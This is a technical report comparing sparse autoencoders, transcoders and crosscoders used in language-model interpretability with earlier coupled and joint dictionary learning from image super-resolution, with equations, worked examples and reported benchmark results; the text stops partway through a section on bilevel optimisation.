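# Transcoders and Crosscoders Compared with Coupled and Joint Dictionary Learning

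## Sparse dictionaries and the ways two of them can be tied together

Dictionary learning is a signal-processing method that learns a set of patterns from many examples of one kind of signal, such as small patches of photographs, so that a weighted sum of a few patterns approximates any example. The set is called the dictionary, each pattern is an atom, and the list of weights for an example is its code. The codes are sparse, meaning that almost all their entries are zero.

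Since about 2023, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations, have applied sparse dictionary learning to the vectors of numbers that pass through a language model. They usually call the dictionary's atoms features, in the hope that each one corresponds to something a person can recognise. Two designs from 2024 extend the method from one signal to several. A transcoder predicts the output of a component of the network from the component's input. A crosscoder describes several layers, or several whole models, with one shared set of features. Image-processing researchers had tied two dictionaries together well before that to describe pairs of signals, such as a coarse image patch and its sharp original. This report compares transcoders and crosscoders with that earlier work to show which of their parts were new.

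### Learning a dictionary from data

Classical signal processing used ready-made dictionaries, above all wavelets, which are families of short, localised wave shapes. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, trace the move to learned dictionaries to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned one from patches of natural images. They wanted to relate the structure of images to theories of the visual cortex. Engineers later found that learned dictionaries restored images considerably better than ready-made ones.

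In the usual notation the training signals are the columns of a matrix X, the atoms are the columns of D, and the codes are the columns of Z. Learning the dictionary means solving

min ‖X − DZ‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ over both D and Z, with no atom longer than 1.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and λ sets how much that sum counts relative to the error. Yang (2010) states the problem in this form in *Image Super-Resolution via Sparse Representation*. Ideally one would limit the number of non-zero weights directly, but finding the best small subset of atoms is computationally intractable in general. The sum of absolute values, called the L1 norm, is a tractable substitute that still pushes most weights to exactly zero. Its practical drawback, as Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) point out in *Online Learning for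 Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, is that no formula connects λ with the number of active atoms. Their typical image problem has patches of 10 × 10 pixels, 200 atoms, at least 100,000 training patches and perhaps 10 active atoms per patch. A dictionary like this, with more atoms than the signal has dimensions, is called overcomplete.

Without the limit on the atoms' length, the penalty would have no useful effect. If an atom enters a signal with weight 3, doubling the atom's length and halving the weight to 1.5 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty on that weight. An optimiser would repeat this indefinitely, and the atoms would grow without bound while the codes became smaller but no sparser. Olshausen and Field avoided the problem by rescaling the atoms during training, and the explicit limit is now the standard remedy. Any method that penalises the size of the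 weights has to prevent this rescaling, and crosscoders do so differently from the older methods.

The problem is not convex in D and Z together, so an algorithm can get stuck in a local optimum. It is convex in either one while the other stays fixed, so an algorithm can alternate between them. Yang's version starts from random atoms of length 1, then solves for the codes with the dictionary fixed and for the dictionary with the codes fixed, repeating until both stop changing. Solving for the codes takes most of the computing time, because each training signal needs its own optimisation.

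Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) proved in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* that this procedure finds the true dictionary, if there is one, when the starting point is close enough and the true atoms overlap little. Dictionaries learned from real data tend to have strongly overlapping atoms, so Mairal and colleagues warn in their 2014 monograph that a signal's code may not be unique. For a single signal, this mostly affects how the code should be interpreted. It becomes a practical difficulty when two signals are supposed to have the same code, because an algorithm that uses only one of them may settle on a different, equally sparse code.

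### What there is to decompose inside a language model

The models discussed here are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after any layer is the initial vector plus all the outputs added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, typically into a much larger number of dimensions, applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate (a neuron), and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original number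 of dimensions. The numbers at any of these points are called activations. Below, "stream" on its own refers more broadly to any one of the signals that a method describes together, whether a layer, a model, a modality such as sound, or an image patch at one resolution.

Single neurons are a poor unit of analysis because many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks do this when the features are sparse, with some interference between them. If large models do it too, an activation is a sparse sum over an overcomplete dictionary, and sparse coding is the natural way to decompose it. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is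 still a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to many concepts for other reasons, and dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not confirm the hypothesis.

### Replacing the optimisation with an encoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network with one hidden layer that reconstructs an activation vector x through a sparse code. It has two halves:

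z = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz + b′.

The first half is the encoder, a matrix multiplication followed by a nonlinear function σ that sets most entries to zero. The second is the decoder, whose matrix D is the dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, observe that the training objective has the same form as in sparse coding. However, a classical solver works on each signal separately, shrinking the weights a little at every pass until they stop changing, whereas the SAE learns a single function that outputs the code in one step. This is nearly a necessity with language models, because a modest experiment can involve a billion tokens and a separate optimisation for each would be very slow. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that learned inference has a long history in sparse coding, so the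 learned encoder did not originate in interpretability research.

The shortcut loses some accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues call this loss the amortisation gap, and they prove that for an encoder of this simple type it cannot be zero, even when a proper solver would recover the code perfectly. Suppose there are three possible features, any two of which may be active, and the network stores them in a plane. The encoder has to produce three numbers, but a linear map of a plane is at most a plane, and applying a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate cannot always recover the correct code. In their experiments on synthetic data, better inference methods gave substantial improvements for little extra computation. One option is to keep the trained decoder, discard the encoder, and solve for each code afresh. The two traditions are close enough to allow this, since an SAE's decoder is an ordinary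 sparse-coding dictionary and its encoder is a fast approximate solver.

In classical sparse coding, a code is the best sparse fit to a signal, so the signal that determines the code is also the one the code reconstructs. An encoder, however, is a function, so a designer can give it one vector and train the decoder to produce another, as in a transcoder.

### How to enforce sparsity

The first SAEs for language models used the L1 penalty. As in earlier dictionary learning, their designers fixed every decoder direction at length 1, so that training could not lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions to compensate. The penalty also causes a problem known as shrinkage. Because it grows with the size of each weight, it pulls down the weights of features that are clearly present, which makes the reconstruction less accurate.

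TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest entries of the code, with k commonly between 32 and 150, and setting the rest to zero. There is no λ to tune, and lengthening an atom gives no advantage because the number of nonzero entries stays the same. But every input gets the same number of active features, regardless of how much there is to describe. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k largest entries across a batch of n inputs, so some inputs can have more active features and others fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so an input's code no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

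Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on activations from two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. At the same average number of active features, it reconstructed the activations better than TopK on both. The number of active features ranged from one on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Results against JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, were mixed. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error at every setting, but this did not guarantee better predictions from the model. When the reconstructions replaced the real activations, predictions suffered less with BatchTopK than with JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting, k = 16.

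The difference between TopK and BatchTopK also appears in the older theory. A penalty applies one λ to the whole data set, while a separate limit on each code acts like a penalty with its own λ for each signal. This is why Mairal and colleagues insist in their monograph that the penalised and constrained problems are not equivalent. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the same distinction for SAEs, showing that TopK implies a separate multiplier for each input and BatchTopK implies one for the whole batch. In this respect BatchTopK is closer than TopK to Yang's 2010 objective, although BatchTopK counts active features and Yang's objective sums their weights.

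### Four choices

When there is more than one stream, a designer must make four decisions, which are enough to classify all the methods compared here.

The first decision is which streams the code is computed from. The answer can differ between training and use, because some methods have both signals during training but only one afterwards. The second is which streams the code must reconstruct. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), the research note that introduced crosscoders, treats SAEs and transcoders as special cases of the crosscoder, and these two decisions distinguish the three. The note also describes a variant that computes its code from the vector before an MLP and must reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output.

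The third decision is how to tie the codes of different streams together. The strictest option, joint dictionary learning, uses a single code for all streams and a separate dictionary for each. Looser designs give each stream its own code and either learn a map from one code to another or only reward similarity between codes. The term "coupled dictionary learning" covers both the strict and the looser designs.

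Sparsity can be enforced by penalizing activations or by limiting how many features are active. With several streams, the method must also determine whether a feature that appears in ten layers is penalized as much as a feature that appears in one, or ten times as much. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions, so the penalty counts every layer in which the feature has a substantial presence. This also prevents the model from reducing the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions, without an explicit limit on length, because the two changes cancel out.

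*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) classifies SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders and some of their relatives by what each is meant to guarantee, which may be that one representation can be translated into another or that both yield the same code, and by whether this holds for individual inputs or only at the level of distributions. That scheme is better for asking whether two models share concepts. For a comparison with image processing, classifying methods by their construction seems more useful, because a method for sharpening photographs may have the same construction as a crosscoder without being intended to provide the same guarantee.

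| Method | Code computed from | Must reconstruct | Tie between streams | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | one activation vector | the same vector | none needed | L1 with atoms of length 1, or a count (TopK, BatchTopK) |
| Transcoder | a component's input | the component's output | one code links input to output | L1 or a count |
| Crosscoder | all layers or models together | all of them | one shared code, one decoder per stream | L1, weighted by decoder lengths |
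| Yang's super-resolution dictionaries, in training | low- and high-resolution patch together | both patches | one shared code, one dictionary per resolution | L1 with limited atom length |
| The same dictionaries, in use | low-resolution patch, with a check that neighbouring results agree | high-resolution patch | the same code, assumed to fit both | L1 |

Yang's method takes up two rows because it resembles a crosscoder in training and a transcoder in use. In training it makes the same first three choices as a crosscoder, but it uses a solver instead of an encoder and a different sparsity penalty. In use it resembles a transcoder because it produces one stream from a code computed on the other. However, a transcoder computes its code from the input alone in both training and use, while Yang's super-resolution dictionaries are trained with codes fitted to both the coarse and fine patches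 and then used with codes fitted only to the coarse one.

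## One sparse code for several signals: super-resolution dictionaries and cross-layer crosscoders

Super-resolution means recovering a sharp image from a blurred and shrunken copy. Many sharp images shrink to the same small one, so a method also needs information about what images usually look like. Yang took that information from pairs of sharp and coarse patches. An earlier version of the method used 100,000 sampled pairs directly as its dictionary and took almost an hour to process one test image. Replacing the sampled pairs with two learned dictionaries of 1,024 atoms each cut the time to 30 seconds. Yang also published the method in a journal article with John Wright, Thomas Huang and Yi Ma. Its training step is the closest precedent for the crosscoder.

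### Two dictionaries as one

Let the columns of X be the sharp patches and the columns of Y the matching coarse ones. A separate dictionary for each would come from two ordinary problems:

min ‖X − D_h Z‖² + λ‖Z‖₁ and min ‖Y − D_l Z‖² + λ‖Z‖₁.

Each problem would have its own codes, and the seventh atom of one dictionary would have no relation to the seventh atom of the other. Yang therefore adds the two objectives together and allows only one Z:

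min (1/N)‖X − D_h Z‖² + (1/M)‖Y − D_l Z‖² + λ(1/N + 1/M)‖Z‖₁.

Here N and M are the numbers of values that describe a sharp patch and a coarse patch. For threefold magnification, a coarse patch of 3 × 3 pixels corresponds to a sharp patch of 9 × 9, so N is 81. Yang doubles the size of the coarse image and applies four filters that measure how brightness changes horizontally and vertically. Each coarse patch then has 6 × 6 × 4 values rather than nine, so M is 144. Dividing by N and M turns each total error into an average error per value. Without these weights, the coarse patch would tend to count for more just because its description is longer.

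The filters are also why the second dictionary, D_l, has to be learned. Yang filters the whole image before cutting out the patches, so a coarse description includes some information about pixels just outside its patch. If the coarse description were a fixed linear function of the sharp patch, D_l would follow from D_h and training would depend only on the sharp patches.

The rest is bookkeeping. A squared error is a sum over the entries of a vector, so the squared errors of two vectors add up to the squared error of one longer vector. Moving the weights inside the squares turns them into 1/√N and 1/√M. Yang then stacks the two sets of patches, and the two dictionaries, on top of each other:

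X_c = [X/√N ; Y/√M] and D_c = [D_h/√N ; D_l/√M],

where the semicolon means "placed above". The objective becomes

min ‖X_c − D_c Z‖² + λ′‖Z‖₁, with λ′ = λ(1/N + 1/M).

This is dictionary learning for a single 225-dimensional signal. Yang solves it with the usual alternating algorithm and limits the norm of each stacked atom as a whole. The algorithm does not distinguish the first 81 entries from the other 144. After training, splitting each atom between these two parts gives a pair of dictionaries whose atoms correspond.

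The training set was 100,000 patch pairs from natural images that Yang collected from the internet. Using 1,024 atoms was a compromise between quality and computing time, which grew roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. On a standard test photograph magnified threefold, the typical pixel error was 7.36 with ordinary interpolation, 6.59 with 256 atoms, 6.36 with 1,024 and 6.23 with 2,048.

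He, Qi and Zaretzki (2013), in *Beta Process Joint Dictionary Learning for Coupled Feature Spaces*, also describe this method as concatenating two spaces so that a single-space method applies. They object that one set of weights has difficulty fitting both signals. For example, if the two parts of an atom have lengths 0.6 and 0.8, the atom contributes to the two signals in the ratio 3 to 4 in every patch. Their model keeps the same active atoms for both signals but lets the weights differ.

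### The crosscoder

Lindsey and colleagues used a shared code to address a different problem. A feature that enters the residual stream at one layer often stays there for many layers, and separate SAEs for each layer must each learn it again. In their example, two features are present in five layers, and the network combines them into a third that is present in the last three. Per-layer SAEs would need 13 features (5 + 5 + 3) to represent these three distinct ones. Lindsey and colleagues also suspected that several MLPs sometimes build a feature jointly, in which case no single layer would show all of it.

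A crosscoder computes its code from all layers at once. With a₁ to a_L as the activation vectors at L layers for the same token,

z = ReLU(W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + … + W_L a_L + b) and â_l = D_l z + b_l for each layer l.

A crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix W_l and decoder D_l for each layer. It adds up the encoder outputs before applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so all layers share one code. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors across layers plus a sparsity penalty.

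Yang's stacking applies here unchanged. We stack the activation vectors into one long vector a, stack the decoders into D, and place the encoders side by side in W. Then Wa equals W₁a₁ + … + W_L a_L, and ‖a − Dz − b′‖² equals the sum of the layers' squared errors, where b′ is the stacked b_l. The crosscoder's encoder, decoder and reconstruction error are therefore those of an SAE on concatenated activations.

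Interpretability researchers know of this equivalence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) write it out for a crosscoder on two models in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, and an Anthropic note on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes such a crosscoder as a single sparse autoencoder for both models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) implements it that way, joining two vectors of 960 numbers into one input of 1,920.

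A small example makes the algebra concrete. Take two layers, A and B, with activations of two numbers each, and two features:

| | Decoder in A | Decoder in B | Stacked atom | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 5 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |

Layer A's reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2), and layer B's is 5 × (0, 0.8) = (0, 4). Adding the stacked atoms with the same weights gives (3, 2, 0, 4), which is the two reconstructions joined end to end.

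The two atoms are perpendicular and have length 1, so the encoder can recover the activations using the same directions as the decoder. For feature 1, layer A contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and layer B contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which add up to the correct activation of 5. Feature 1 points along the first axis in layer A and the second axis in layer B, but it is still one feature because it has one activation.

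### Where the sparsity rule matters

Whether a crosscoder has Yang's objective depends on the remaining term, the sparsity penalty. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways to weight this L1 penalty. One multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's stacked decoder. In the example, both stacked atoms have length 1, so the penalty is 5 + 2 = 7.

After rescaling, this version becomes Yang's objective with a learned encoder in place of the solver. Dividing every stacked atom by its length and multiplying its activation by that length leaves the reconstruction unchanged. All atoms then have length 1, and the penalty is the plain sum of the new activations. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the encoder can produce the new activations directly. Two minor differences remain. A crosscoder's activations cannot be negative, whereas Yang's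 weights can have either sign, and a crosscoder learns a constant offset for each layer, whereas Yang subtracts the average brightness of each patch.

The other version uses the sum of the decoder lengths, so feature 1 contributes 5 × (0.6 + 0.8) = 7 to the penalty instead of 5, while feature 2, which exists in only one layer, still contributes 2. Lindsey and colleagues used this version in all their experiments, partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs, though they acknowledge that the stacked version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. This penalty differs from Yang's, and the discussion of shared and exclusive features below covers its effect on which features end up in one stream or several.

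A crosscoder that keeps only the k largest latent activations is exactly a TopK SAE on the concatenated layer activations. It minimizes the same reconstruction error as Yang's method but without the L1 penalty, so there is no penalty to weight.

Published BatchTopK crosscoders are less uniform in how they select features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) averages the two encoders' outputs and keeps the largest averages, and *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) also selects by activation alone. Minder and colleagues first multiply each activation by the sum of the feature's decoder lengths, which can change which features are kept. Suppose feature 1, with lengths 0.6 and 0.8, has the same activation as another feature, with lengths 0 and 1.2. Feature 1 ranks higher by summed length (1.4 against 1.2) but lower by stacked length (1.0 against 1.2).

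This qualifies the equivalence only slightly. Rescaling each feature so that its decoder lengths add up to 1 removes the weighting from the selection rule. The result is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on concatenated activations, with an unusual convention for the length of an atom. Minder and colleagues also tried ranking by stacked length, but it did not find more features that were really specific to one of their two models.

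### Balancing the streams

Yang's weights and the crosscoder's preprocessing both prevent one stream from dominating the error. Yang divides by the number of dimensions, which would weight all layers of a transformer's residual stream equally because they have the same number. The crosscoder's preprocessing corrects for differences in the size of the activations. If vectors have a typical length of 10 in one layer and 1 in another, a 10% error adds 1 to the squared error in the first layer but only 0.01 in the second. Without the preprocessing, training would put little weight on reconstructing the second layer well.

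Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalise each layer's activations before training. Dividing a layer's activations by a number s is equivalent to weighting its squared reconstruction error by 1/s², so their reconstruction loss is also a weighted sum of squared errors, with weights based on the measured size of the activations rather than their dimension. A correction for size might also have been useful in Yang's case, since brightness values and filter outputs don't necessarily vary by similar amounts.

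Equalising the layers' overall size may still leave a problem inside each layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a crosscoder's 50 highest-ranked features reappear when training starts from a different random seed, using layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B, an open language model. With one output scale for both layers, 2.7% of these features reappeared. A separate scale for each layer raised this only to 3.3%. When the crosscoder left out each layer's first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and passed it on separately, 93% reappeared. Leaving out a random direction had no such effect. In this model, at least, the dominant direction in each layer affected whether features reappeared far more than the balance between layers did.

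### The same direction or the same activations

A model's layers can also share a dictionary instead of a code. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) took this approach with BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers, and pooled the vectors from all layers as if they were examples of one kind of signal. Bruno Olshausen, who pioneered learned dictionaries, was a co-author. The paper used a classical method, non-negative sparse coding, with a solver to find each code.

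In matrix notation, the two approaches differ in the direction of stacking. For two layers, with A₁ and A₂ holding their activations,

Yun: [A₁, A₂] ≈ D [Z₁, Z₂], with the layers side by side;

crosscoder: [A₁ ; A₂] ≈ [D₁ ; D₂] Z, with the layers on top of each other.

An atom in Yun's version has the same direction in every layer, but it can be active on different words in different layers. A crosscoder feature instead has one activation per token, shared by all layers, and its direction can change from layer to layer.

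In the small example, feature 1 points along the first axis in layer A and along the second in layer B. A single dictionary for both layers would represent it with two unrelated atoms. It would also use the same atom for feature 2 in layer A and feature 1 in layer B, because both point along the second axis.

Yun's approach has the advantage of showing how an atom's meaning develops across layers. One atom was active on the word "left". At the input it did not distinguish "she left the house" from "the left wing", but by layer 4 it responded mainly to the verb. Its activation at that layer, used alone to detect the verb, had an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected.) Another atom came to represent measurements with a conversion in brackets,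 such as inches followed by centimetres. None of its 200 strongest activations fitted that description at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A single crosscoder feature cannot represent such a development, because it would have to be active on different words at different layers.

Yun and colleagues also plotted how strongly each atom was active in each layer, using the average of its 1,000 largest weights. The curves were smooth, which they took as a sign that information is carried forward through the network and fades gradually. Their method can only detect this for information that keeps the same direction across layers. A crosscoder can test whether features usually keep their direction, because it does not assume that they do.

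### Eighteen layers

Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders on the residual stream of all layers of an 18-layer model and compared them with sets of 18 separate SAEs. They presented the work as preliminary. Both methods used the same L1 coefficient, and the researchers searched for the best number of features and training steps for each compute budget.

The computation needed to train a crosscoder explains much of the result. Every feature has an encoder and a decoder direction in all 18 layers, so training a crosscoder with F features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with F features each. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder takes 18 times as much computation as the SAEs.

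At an equal total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss because the separate SAEs used many of their features to describe the same thing in several layers. At equal training compute, the SAEs did better. With large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. At least by this measure, finding the redundancy between layers during training takes more computation than it saves.

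The loss sums the reconstruction error over all layers and penalizes a feature for every layer it appears in. For a short description of the whole network, it makes more sense to count each active feature once. By that measure, the crosscoder did far better than the per-layer SAEs, because a feature present in all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs. Grouping similar SAE features after training might achieve the same result, but Lindsey and colleagues expected this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random and may divide the same activations differently in each layer.

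They also tried to reduce computation by restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved almost linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no small window gave most of the benefit. This fits what they saw in the decoders, where most features were strongest in one layer and weakened before and after it, often gradually. Many features still had substantial decoder lengths in most or all layers.

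The decoder directions showed whether a feature's direction changes between layers, which Yun's method could not do. A feature's directions in different layers were much more similar than chance would predict, but they also drifted considerably, even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a stable direction, while others lasted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Residual connections alone would leave a feature's direction unchanged, so the later layers must be altering many of these features. A dictionary with one direction per atom would split them across several atoms.

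### How many layers a feature depends on

These findings about how features spread across layers rest on the lengths of their decoders, which show where a feature contributes to the reconstruction but not where its activation comes from. In the small example, suppose the encoder for feature 1 ignores layer A and multiplies the second number in layer B by 1.25. The activation is still 1.25 × 4 = 5, and the reconstruction is still perfect. Judged by its decoder, feature 1 belongs to both layers, although its activation is computed from layer B alone.

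Demou and colleagues devised a measure for this called functional coherence. They set the input from one layer to zero, leave the others unchanged, and record the average fractional change in the feature's activation. They repeat this for every layer, then divide the sum of the changes by the largest one. The result is 1 if the feature depends on only one layer and equals the number of layers if all matter equally. Norm coherence is the same calculation with decoder lengths instead of activation changes.

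For feature 1 with its original encoder, removing layer A lowers the activation from 5 to 3.2, a relative change of 0.36, and removing layer B lowers it to 1.8, a relative change of 0.64. Functional coherence is therefore (0.36 + 0.64)/0.64, or about 1.6. With the encoder that ignores layer A, it is exactly 1. Norm coherence is (0.6 + 0.8)/0.8 = 1.75 for both encoders, so it does not distinguish them.

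Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 64 active features per token. Their plots for Pythia-410M show average norm coherence above 7 out of a possible 8, but average functional coherence of only about 2. A typical feature thus helped reconstruct nearly all eight layers, while its activation depended on one or two.

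They blame two properties of the standard design. The weights for different layers are separate, unconnected parameters, and the training loss does not penalise a feature for depending on a single layer. The learned encoder probably contributes too. A solver like Yang's finds the code that best fits all streams, so an atom's weight normally depends on every stream in which the atom has a substantial part. A learned encoder can compute the weight from fewer streams, and neighbouring layers of a residual stream are so similar that leaving most of them out may reduce accuracy only slightly.

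Activation size may also matter. Demou and colleagues don't describe normalising the separate layers, so a layer with large activations could dominate both the loss and the encoder's sum. Repeating the measurement on a crosscoder with normalised layers, such as the one Lindsey and colleagues trained, would help check this.

Their remedy, the fmxcoder, has two parts. The first connects the weights of different layers. The encoder and decoder are each a three-dimensional table with one entry for each combination of activation coordinate, feature and layer. A standard crosscoder learns every entry separately. An fmxcoder learns one small matrix for each coordinate, one for each feature and one for each layer, and computes an entry by multiplying the three corresponding matrices and summing the diagonal of the product. Changing a layer's matrix therefore affects all features at that layer, and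 changing a feature's matrix affects that feature at all layers. The fmxcoder had about as many parameters in total as the standard crosscoder.

The second part is masking. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being set to zero for any given token, but the fmxcoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer's input. A feature that depends on a single layer fails when that layer is missing, but a feature that draws on several layers can still be active.

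Demou and colleagues tested the features on six text classification tasks, such as recognising a text's language or topic, by measuring how well the single best feature identified a class. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
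| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did worse than separate SAEs on three of the four models, and the fmxcoder did better than both on all four. The fmxcoder's reconstruction error was also roughly 30 to 50% lower than the standard crosscoder's. On Gemma, the fmxcoder's error was still higher than the SAEs' (2.03 against 1.58), although with the same settings an SAE has 64 active features for one layer and a crosscoder has 64 for all eight layers.

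Connecting the weights alone improved the F1 scores and the reconstruction but left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled the coherence but lowered the F1 scores by 5 to 9 points. The large gains on the classification tasks therefore did not come from features that depend on more layers. In further tests on Pythia-410M, no setting gave both the best F1 score and the highest coherence.

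Other evidence suggests that coherent features are more meaningful. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma, features with a coherence near 7 responded to US states and cities, words of advocacy or supernatural beings, while features with a coherence of 1 responded to digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. A language model rated 3,319 of the masked fmxcoder's features as having a clear meaning, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. That comparison changes both parts of the design at once, and Demou and colleagues warn that the rater was not always reliable and that each main result comes from a single training run. The narrower point, that decoder lengths do not show how many layers a feature depends on, seems well supported.

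Masking also prepares the encoder for a missing stream, which is the normal case when super-resolution dictionaries are in use.

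## Predicting one signal from another: coupled dictionaries and transcoders

At test time, a super-resolution method has only the coarse image. *Joint Dictionary Learning for Example-Based Image Super-Resolution* (Sahraee-Ardakan and Joneidi, 2017) describes Yang's procedure for this case. The program cuts the image into overlapping patches. For each coarse patch y, it subtracts the average brightness and finds the code z that minimises ‖y − D_l z‖² + λ‖z‖₁. It then multiplies z by the sharp dictionary D_h and adds the average brightness back. Finally, it combines the overlapping sharp patches into one image.

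This works only if the code that fits the coarse patch also fits the sharp one. Yang's training uses both patches to find codes that fit both. Couzinie-Devy, Mairal and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Dictionary Learning for Deblurring and Digital Zoom* that a code inferred from the coarse patch alone is not guaranteed to produce a good sharp patch. The difference between the code inferred from one stream and the code inferred from all of them is called code mismatch.

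### Two atoms that look alike

Suppose that a sharp patch is a row of four pixels, and that the coarse patch has two numbers, the average of the first two pixels and the average of the last two. The dictionary has two atoms:

| | Sharp part | Coarse part | Length of the stacked atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atom A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Atom B | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | √5 ≈ 2.24 |

Half the training patches look like A and half like B. Joint training can represent each pair with one atom and almost no error, because the sharp patch shows which atom is correct.

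In use, the coarse patch (1, 0) fits both atoms equally well, so the solver picks the one with the smaller L1 penalty. With both stacked atoms scaled to length 1, A needs a weight of 1.73 to produce (1, 0) and B needs 2.24, so the solver always picks A. This gives the right result for patches like A but a squared error of 1² + 1² = 2 for patches like B. The average error is therefore 1, although the training error was almost zero.

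Half of this error is unavoidable, because the coarse patch contains no information about which sharp patch it came from. The best single guess is the average of the two, (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which has a squared error of 0.5 for either patch. The other half comes from code mismatch, and better training can remove it.

Atoms in real dictionaries rarely have identical coarse parts, but blurring makes them more alike. Zeyde, Elad and Protter (2011), in *On Single Image Scale-Up Using Sparse-Representations*, warn that a solver may therefore choose the wrong atoms for a coarse patch even when the sharp atoms overlap little. They hope such errors are rare, and note that a wrong code does not always give a bad sharp patch and that averaging overlapping patches reduces the effect of mistakes.

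### Training with the code available in use

Zeyde and colleagues changed the training in a way that reduces the mismatch anyway. They first learn D_l from the coarse patches alone, with at most three active atoms per patch. This also gives the codes Z that the method will find in use. They then keep the codes fixed and choose the sharp dictionary that best reproduces the sharp patches X from them:

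D_h = X Zᵀ (Z Zᵀ)⁻¹.

This is ordinary least squares and takes a few seconds. In the example, it replaces the sharp part of atom A with the average (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), reducing the error from 1 to 0.5.

Super-resolution papers usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error in decibels (dB). A gain of 1 dB means about 20% less squared error. On 14 test images magnified threefold, Zeyde and colleagues report an average of 28.7 dB, against 28.3 for Yang's method and 27.5 for ordinary interpolation. A version that also accounts for the averaging of overlapping patches when fitting D_h reached 28.8. However, their method also differs from Yang's in the solver, the number of active atoms and the preprocessing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the two-step fit contributed.

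Sahraee-Ardakan and Joneidi provide a cleaner test because they propose the same two-step fit with an L1 penalty but keep Yang's other settings, including 1,024 atoms and the same 80,000 training pairs. The average over five images rose from 29.93 to 30.02 dB, a difference they could not see in the images. Either the mismatch does little harm on ordinary photographs, or refitting only the sharp dictionary leaves most of it in place.

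The second explanation is plausible because the coarse dictionary is still learned from coarse patches alone. Suppose that B's coarse part is (1, 0.1) instead of (1, 0). The dictionary could use the atom (1, 0.05) for both patches, with a squared error of only 0.0025 each. Separating them would reduce the coarse error very little, even though confusing them causes a much larger error in the sharp patch.

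Bilevel optimisation addresses this by training both dictionaries on the error in the sharp patch:

min ‖x − D_h z*(y)‖² over D_h and D_l, where z*(y) is the z that minimises ‖y − D_l z‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

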